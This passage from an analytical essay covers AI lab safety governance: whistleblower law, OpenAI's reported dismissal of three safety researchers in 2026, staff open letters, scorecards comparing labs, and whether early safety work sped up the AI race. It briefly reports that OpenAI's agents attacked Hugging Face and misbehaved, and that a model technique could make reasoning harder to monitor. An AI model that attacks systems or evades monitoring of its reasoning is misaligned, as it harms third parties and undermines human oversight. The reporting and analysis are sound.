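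California has made part of the second principle compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act also bars developers of the most advanced models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

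These provisions protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A sales engineer who found evidence of such a risk would have to rely on other laws. The provisions also don't cover telling a journalist or an outside safety organisation, which became important in October 2026.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment. A week later the three published a four-page letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that advise on or oversee safety. The table lists the reasons they say OpenAI gave them, as reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment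 to safety* (NPR, 2026).

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason given, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | The same inquiry; talks between companies on keeping models monitorable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and never shared company secrets |
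| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

OpenAI had invited METR to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined internal records and reported in late August on how large the attack was and how badly the agents behaved. Korbak said OpenAI put nothing in writing and did not tell him which messages it objected to. After the meeting, a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

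The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that the technique behind Astra might make its reasoning harder to monitor. Current models write out much of their reasoning as text, which people or other models can check for signs of misbehaviour. A model that did less of its reasoning in text would be harder to supervise. Balesni was trying to get rival companies to agree not to build such models, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that the leak had damaged this work.

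OpenAI rejected the three researchers' account. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said "a thorough investigation" had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

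OpenAI has not said which policies the three broke, what information they mishandled or who received it. It is also unclear whether managers treated the three cases as connected. METR declined to comment. According to 凤凰网, Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but argued that whether such a damaging step was justified depended heavily on the kind of information involved.

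Both accounts could be partly true. The three wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the unprecedented Hugging Face inquiry. A researcher could therefore break a written rule while doing what colleagues had long considered normal. OpenAI has good reasons to guard its secrets, some of which could help an attacker or a careless competitor. An employer may also have to keep the details of a dismissal private. But staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what they are still allowed to do. Some may stop talking to outside researchers altogether, even if OpenAI never intended that.

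OpenAI had already fired a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, in a similar dispute in April 2024. He said the stated reason was that he had shared a document about preparing for AGI with three outside researchers, after removing what he considered sensitive. He had earlier sent directors a memo about weak security, and had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign over Altman's removal. Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI #8*, stressed that this was only Aschenbrenner's side, though OpenAI had not answered it after more than a week.

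The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. It did not, and in November it invited staff from METR and three other organisations to work inside the company. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to get rid of outside scrutiny, but it does not explain what Korbak did wrong.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned within days of the first reports and explained why in The Atlantic. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. According to 凤凰网, he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no link between his resignation and the dismissals.

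Robinson argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. This method, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, guarantees occasional failures, and he thought the failures were growing as systems became more capable. GPT-2's staged release in 2019 relied on similar reasoning, but the worst likely result then was a flood of fake articles.

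The safety staffer who quit OpenAI wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where slow planning and several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and blamed a lack of care on the rush from one launch to the next. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

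Robinson's criticism is notable because he had helped write the rules. If a safety framework's main author thinks the culture around it is broken, the policy has probably not become the norm he hoped for. He was also unusually free to speak. Some readers online remarked that people in AI seem to raise moral objections after they have made their money, and wanted every departing critic to disclose their equity. That would be useful to know, but it would not show whether Robinson was right about OpenAI's safeguards.

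Others have waited until they were leaving to speak at length. Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities as he resigned in 2024, and Turner described his campaign against Google's Pentagon contract after quitting. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI research scientist, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT and announced her decision in the New York Times in February 2026. Tech Brew (2026) quotes her warning that advertising "creates strong incentives" for OpenAI "to override its own rules". Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had not coordinated their departures, and that people were "sort of individually giving up".

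### How many staff share the concern

Current employees more often speak in groups. In early 2026 hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their companies to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's demands, as reported in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Both companies signed agreements with the Pentagon anyway.

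A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July. The signatories warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. One saved version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, and Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 the next day.

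*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a count from the first evening that compares each company's signatures with the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The LinkedIn totals are rough, and people who did not sign may have agreed with the request or never seen it. The ranking matches the movement of cautious staff from OpenAI and DeepMind to Anthropic. But Anthropic's chief executive and several of its other founders signed, which made it easier for their employees to sign. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too. The letter is therefore good evidence of widespread concern, but weaker evidence that people can oppose their managers. Even so, 267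 of the 1,134 signatures on a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), almost a quarter, were anonymous.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who by then worked at Thinking Machines, another lab, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. If Bicchieri is right about how norms work, the statement could strengthen a norm, because a worried engineer can now see hundreds of colleagues' names on it.

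In November, Axios reported more specific fears in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. Many employees at the two companies no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. A report of this kind cannot show how common each view was. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

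### Healthy dissent or failed channels

Employees who expect managers to act on a warning have little reason to resign over it or take it to a newspaper. Public dissent is some evidence that internal channels have failed, especially when it comes from people such as Robinson and Turner who had already tried to improve their companies from within. But the public record makes those channels look worse than they are, because objections that work usually stay private. Private objections may, for example, have helped persuade OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

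The labs' reactions suggest that the norm still exists. OpenAI apologised for its exit agreements in 2024, and in 2026 it denied punishing anyone for raising concerns, rather than claiming it had the right to. Its leaders seem to accept that staff may criticise the company, or at least to expect a backlash if they said otherwise. Former employees can also speak with less financial risk than they could before May 2024.

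The norm protects staff who voice opinions much better than staff who share evidence. More than a thousand people said that AI might become uncontrollable, some alongside their own chief executive, and no lab is known to have punished them for it. Telling an outsider how a particular model failed is riskier, because the details may be confidential and managers can treat the conversation as a leak. Yet outsiders need those details to judge whether a general warning is justified.

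Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such a rule would protect both staff and company secrets, since researchers would no longer have to guess what they can share. It would also make a future dismissal easier to judge, because colleagues could compare what the researcher did with what the rule allowed.

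## How much early engagement caused

The employees who protested at OpenAI and DeepMind were defending expectations that early safety researchers had argued for. That does not prove that the researchers created those expectations, since customers, courts and governments might have pushed the labs towards the same habits anyway. The best available test is to compare labs that had safety staff early with labs that did not.

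### Eight labs compared

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had people working on the risks of advanced AI from their early years. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers have no comparable history. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. The Chinese developers compared here are Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

The three labs with early safety staff were the first to publish safety frameworks. When 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish such frameworks, only these three had already released detailed ones, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The March 2025 edition lists twelve frameworks, including Meta's and a draft from xAI. xAI published its final version that August, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Most of the other entries in the table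 come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

| Lab | First safety framework | System cards and test results | Outside testing | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Regular | Some, but no independent audit | Substantial |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Usual, but none for GPT-4.1 | Strong, though it pays testers | Substantial |
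| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Usual, but sometimes late and less detailed | Some, though it pays testers | Substantial |
| Meta | By March 2025 | More tests than before, but none on manipulation | Increasing | Has begun to address extreme risks |
| xAI | Draft by March 2025, final in August 2025 | No card when it released Grok 4 | Little to assess | No sign of a meaningful safety team |
| Alibaba | None | Some results on misaligned behaviour | Little to assess | Little on extreme risks |
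| Z.ai | None | Little to assess | Little to assess | Some, built into products |
| DeepSeek | None | Little to assess | Little to assess | Little on extreme risks |

If these eight labs had adopted frameworks in a random order, the three with early safety staff would have come first only one time in 56, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the calculation cannot separate the effect of safety staff from other things the three labs share, such as having the most capable models. The labs are also not independent cases, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought their habits with them.

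### What the scorecards measure

For its latest index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades but didn't set weights for the indicators within an area, so a reviewer who cared most about whistleblowing could base the governance grade mostly on that.

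Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter method in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight promises companies made to the White House starting in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of 480 (about 76%). The whole team settled the rest.

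Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored only the text of twelve safety frameworks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for wording like "may consider" than for "will".

| Lab | Safety index, 2026 (A = 4, C = 2) | White House promises | Text of safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 80.0% | 34% |
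| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 83.3% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 76.7% (Google) | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 66.7% | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Not scored | No framework |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | Not scored | No framework |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Not scored | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Not scored | No framework |

On the index, the labs with early safety staff average 2.3 (about a C+), and the other five average 0.8 (about a D-). The gap looks less impressive on the other two scorecards.

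OpenAI, Anthropic and Google met an average of 24 of the 30 White House indicators. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which are also large developers, met about 21, and the remaining ten companies about 12. Most of the gap between the top three and the rest of the industry is therefore between big developers and smaller or more specialised firms. All six big developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes advice on carrying out safety commitments, so some of the early labs' habits may have spread to Microsoft, Amazon and Meta through it.

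The framework scores also fit the theory poorly. DeepMind has employed safety researchers for much longer than Meta, yet its written policy scored slightly lower because it relied more on discretionary phrases. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. SaferAI had helped G42 with its policy, so the graders were partly marking their own organisation's work. G42's case also suggests that a company can get a relatively detailed policy by asking outsiders for advice.

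### The bias towards labs that publish

All three scorecards reward disclosure. A lab that tests its models carefully and publishes nothing scores about the same as a lab that doesn't test them. Safety researchers build their careers on publications, so a lab that employs many of them will usually have more published work for graders to assess, whether or not its decisions are safer.

One of the index's ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey, which xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that their official statements are true. It also stopped collecting evidence before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI's C grade does not reflect the worst known failure of its safeguards.

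Public documents can omit failures as well as good work. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because the company worked with two child-safety organisations. An index reviewer later called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding.

The graders also belong to the same small field as many of the people whose influence this section assesses. Jaan Tallinn, the early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, helped found the Future of Life Institute. Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, runs the Berkeley centre that received one of Open Philanthropy's largest academic grants. The graders' judgments may be right, but they are likely to view a lab more favourably if its staff share their concerns. For example, one of the six areas they grade is preparation for AI that threatens human survival.

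The grades for current harms depend less on what a company writes about itself, because they are based largely on standard tests of its models and on known incidents. OpenAI and DeepMind got a C for current harms, and Alibaba and Z.ai got a C-. The gap is much wider in governance, where OpenAI got a C, DeepMind a C-, Alibaba a D- and Z.ai an F. Having safety staff early seems to be associated more strongly with how a lab explains and oversees its work than with how its models behave.

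This comparison may still underestimate how much the early researchers improved model behaviour. Christiano and colleagues published their work on learning from human feedback, so any developer could use it. If every lab adopts a method, it improves all of their models, and a scorecard comparing the labs would not show its effect.

### The Seoul deadline

The companies that signed in Seoul had until the Paris summit, on 10 February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). If the deadline caused the later frameworks, we would expect them to have appeared by about that date, even at companies with little interest in safety. We would also expect many of them to lack detail, and companies that never signed to have published none.

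Nine more developers published a framework or a draft between the Seoul summit and March 2025. The median score for the twelve frameworks was only 18%. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's final version dropped the specific limits on dangerous capabilities that its draft had contained. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments and have published no framework.

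A deadline alone was not enough, however. Four more companies joined the original 16, and six of the 20, including Zhipu and the French developer Mistral, had still published nothing when METR listed them in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

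The Paris deadline can't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks, because both did so before it was set. It may have influenced DeepMind, which published in the same month as the summit and probably knew what governments were planning. Anthropic published almost 17 months before the deadline, OpenAI about 14 and DeepMind about 9. If the three labs would otherwise have waited for governments to ask, early engagement brought their frameworks forward by roughly that much.

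Early engagement may have had a wider effect because governments borrowed the idea of responsible scaling policies, which METR introduced in 2023 and Anthropic tried first. Officials at the Seoul summit could then ask other companies for something that three leading labs were already doing. Without those examples, the officials might have asked for less or taken longer to agree on what to ask for. The early advocates probably influenced Meta and xAI indirectly, although neither had hired them.

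### Customers, courts and regulators

Every large developer faces commercial and legal pressure. That pressure should lead them all to adopt the precautions that help sell a product or avoid a lawsuit, and few others.

The White House study fits this prediction well. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also how they advertise them. But 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, a precaution customers rarely see. Early safety staff should matter most for work like this, which brings in no revenue, and some evidence suggests they did. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the US government, and only they tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments. Google did neither, although it owned DeepMind.

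Lawsuits have become a stronger force. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, claiming that chatbots encouraged relatives who later killed themselves. One family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. Such cases give every company a reason to fix faults that lawyers can point to. They also show the limits of the early effort, whose researchers mostly worried about much more powerful systems.

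New laws are having an effect too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Laws explain this shared movement better than they explain the differences between the companies. xAI and Anthropic are both American and subject to the same rules, yet their index scores are two points apart. Mistral is based in the European Union, which has the strictest AI law, and came last of the nine companies with 0.33. The European Commission could not fine developers until August 2026, after the institute had finished collecting evidence, so later editions of the index will be a fairer test of the law's effect.

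China needs a separate explanation because its developers answer to binding national rules, and the index's reviewers thought these developers' grades mostly reflected those rules. Chinese companies have also made safety commitments that mirror the Seoul ones, according to a Carnegie article listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A Chinese lab may therefore have real safeguards without publishing the documents that American graders look for.

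### Founders who already cared

Early safety staff and good practices could have the same cause. A founder who worries about AI will hire people to study its dangers and will also be more willing to adopt precautions. In that case the staff might add little, and outside money and advice might add even less.

If this explanation is right, the founders' concern should have come before the outside help, and it did. DeepMind's founders asked Google for safety conditions two years before Open Philanthropy made AI a priority. OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about safety research. Anthropic's founders had worked on safety for years before they started the company.

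It also predicts that any lab with a founder worried about AI will be fairly careful, but xAI doesn't fit this well. Musk warned about AI before most technology executives did, joined DeepMind's safety board and helped start OpenAI, but his own lab got an F. The index's reviewers found no procedure at xAI that links a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

This is some evidence that a worried founder needs colleagues and institutions that turn the worry into routine work. But it is a single case with other possible explanations. xAI started eight years after OpenAI and had to catch up quickly, and Musk's idea of safety may differ from that of the people who graded him.

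Founders' beliefs and outside engagement probably reinforced each other. Shane Legg already believed AI was dangerous, but he still needed researchers to work with, and fellowships and grants helped supply them. Funders can make people who are already inclined to be careful more effective without changing their minds. The comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed, because no well-funded lab with worried founders was deliberately left without outside engagement.

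### Where the difference disappears

If early engagement had created lasting norms, the labs with early safety staff should have kept their most demanding promises longer than Meta did. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause development. The Future of Life Institute also found that between 2024 and 2026 all four reversed earlier bans on military use. The main exception is Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, though Anthropic was defending two specific limits on military work that it had otherwise accepted.

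Early safety staff probably influenced when labs adopted certain practices, what their policies covered and how much they disclosed. The evidence that these staff made labs more willing to give something up is much weaker.

### The case that engagement did harm

A lab can be more careful than its rivals and still make the world less safe by speeding up the race. People worried about AI helped found or support all three labs that now lead the field, and each new lab put pressure on the others.

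Much of the evidence comes from Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Hassabis had hoped that a single group of elite scientists would build the most powerful AI slowly and carefully. Musk and Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at the only meeting of its safety board, then backed OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's most safety-minded staff later left to start Anthropic. According to Mallaby, OpenAI then rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Anthropic had held back its own model partly to avoid a race, but its existence helped to start one. A few months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Mallaby concludes that labs had little incentive to be gradual once the public had embraced ChatGPT.

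Musk later added xAI, so his objection to one powerful lab had helped to produce several.

The early effort also gave the labs staff and respectability. In 2017, Benjamin Ross Hoffman warned that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI would look like an endorsement, and later critics argued that the relationship encouraged effective altruists to apply for jobs there. Some of those recruits were very good at making models more powerful. In a 2023 debate among effective altruists, one participant guessed that such staff at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. He considered the grant trivial by comparison and said it was not the reason most of them worked there. He still thought their presence had probably been good overall.

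Christiano guessed that his own four years of work at OpenAI had an effect of a few days. He was estimating one person's contribution, so the two figures do not contradict each other. Neither was measured, though, so using them to judge the early effort means relying mostly on intuition.

### Whether the race would have come anyway

Defenders of the early effort reply that others would have built the same technology with fewer precautions. Karnofsky took this view of OpenAI in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress was bad, all else equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI was probably much more interested in the risks than whatever company would have replaced it. He called the claim that OpenAI had done net harm "highly debatable" and did not accept it. He also distinguished the company from the grant, which was meant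 to buy a role in its early decisions.

Moskovitz likewise thinks that OpenAI would have existed without the grant. Christiano conceded more to the critics about the role of safety-minded people in training large language models, but none of the three has concluded that the early effort as a whole was a mistake.

Other companies were interested before most of this engagement began. By late 2012, Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, had declined to invest more, partly because he thought AI had become too mainstream. Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did. Companies of that size were competing for the same few researchers, so some kind of race was likely. Mallaby leans towards thinking it was inevitable.

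But an inevitable race can still start earlier than it had to. ChatGPT's timing apparently depended on a rumour about one particular rival, so it is hard to believe every step would have come on the same date. Even a year's delay could have been valuable if governments and researchers had used it. Defenders therefore have to show that replacement labs would have moved about as fast, not just that they would have moved eventually.

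Meta and xAI are the best available evidence of what those replacements might have been like, and their grades support the claim that the replacements would have been less careful. The replacements might have been even less careful than the grades suggest, since Meta and xAI could copy policies that the early labs had already written. On the other hand, both companies developed their most powerful models in a race already under way, and a company that led the field without close rivals might have taken more time.

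The criticism also applies more to some parts of the effort than to others. Open Philanthropy's grant came more than a year after OpenAI's launch and was soon tiny compared with Microsoft's investment, so it probably had little effect on the pace of AI. Defenders of the grant add that its failure was not obvious in advance, since traders on prediction markets thought Altman might well stay out after the board removed him. Founding a new lab is much harder to defend as harmless, because a lab competes for customers, staff and computing power for as long as it exists.

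The defence of Anthropic, and of OpenAI before it, therefore depends on precautions lasting as long as the competition does. Russell now doubts they will. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, he said that companies had backed away from promises to release new systems only with suitable safeguards, and were now planning releases "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". If he is right, the benefit of having careful founders in the race is shrinking, while their companies still add to the competition.
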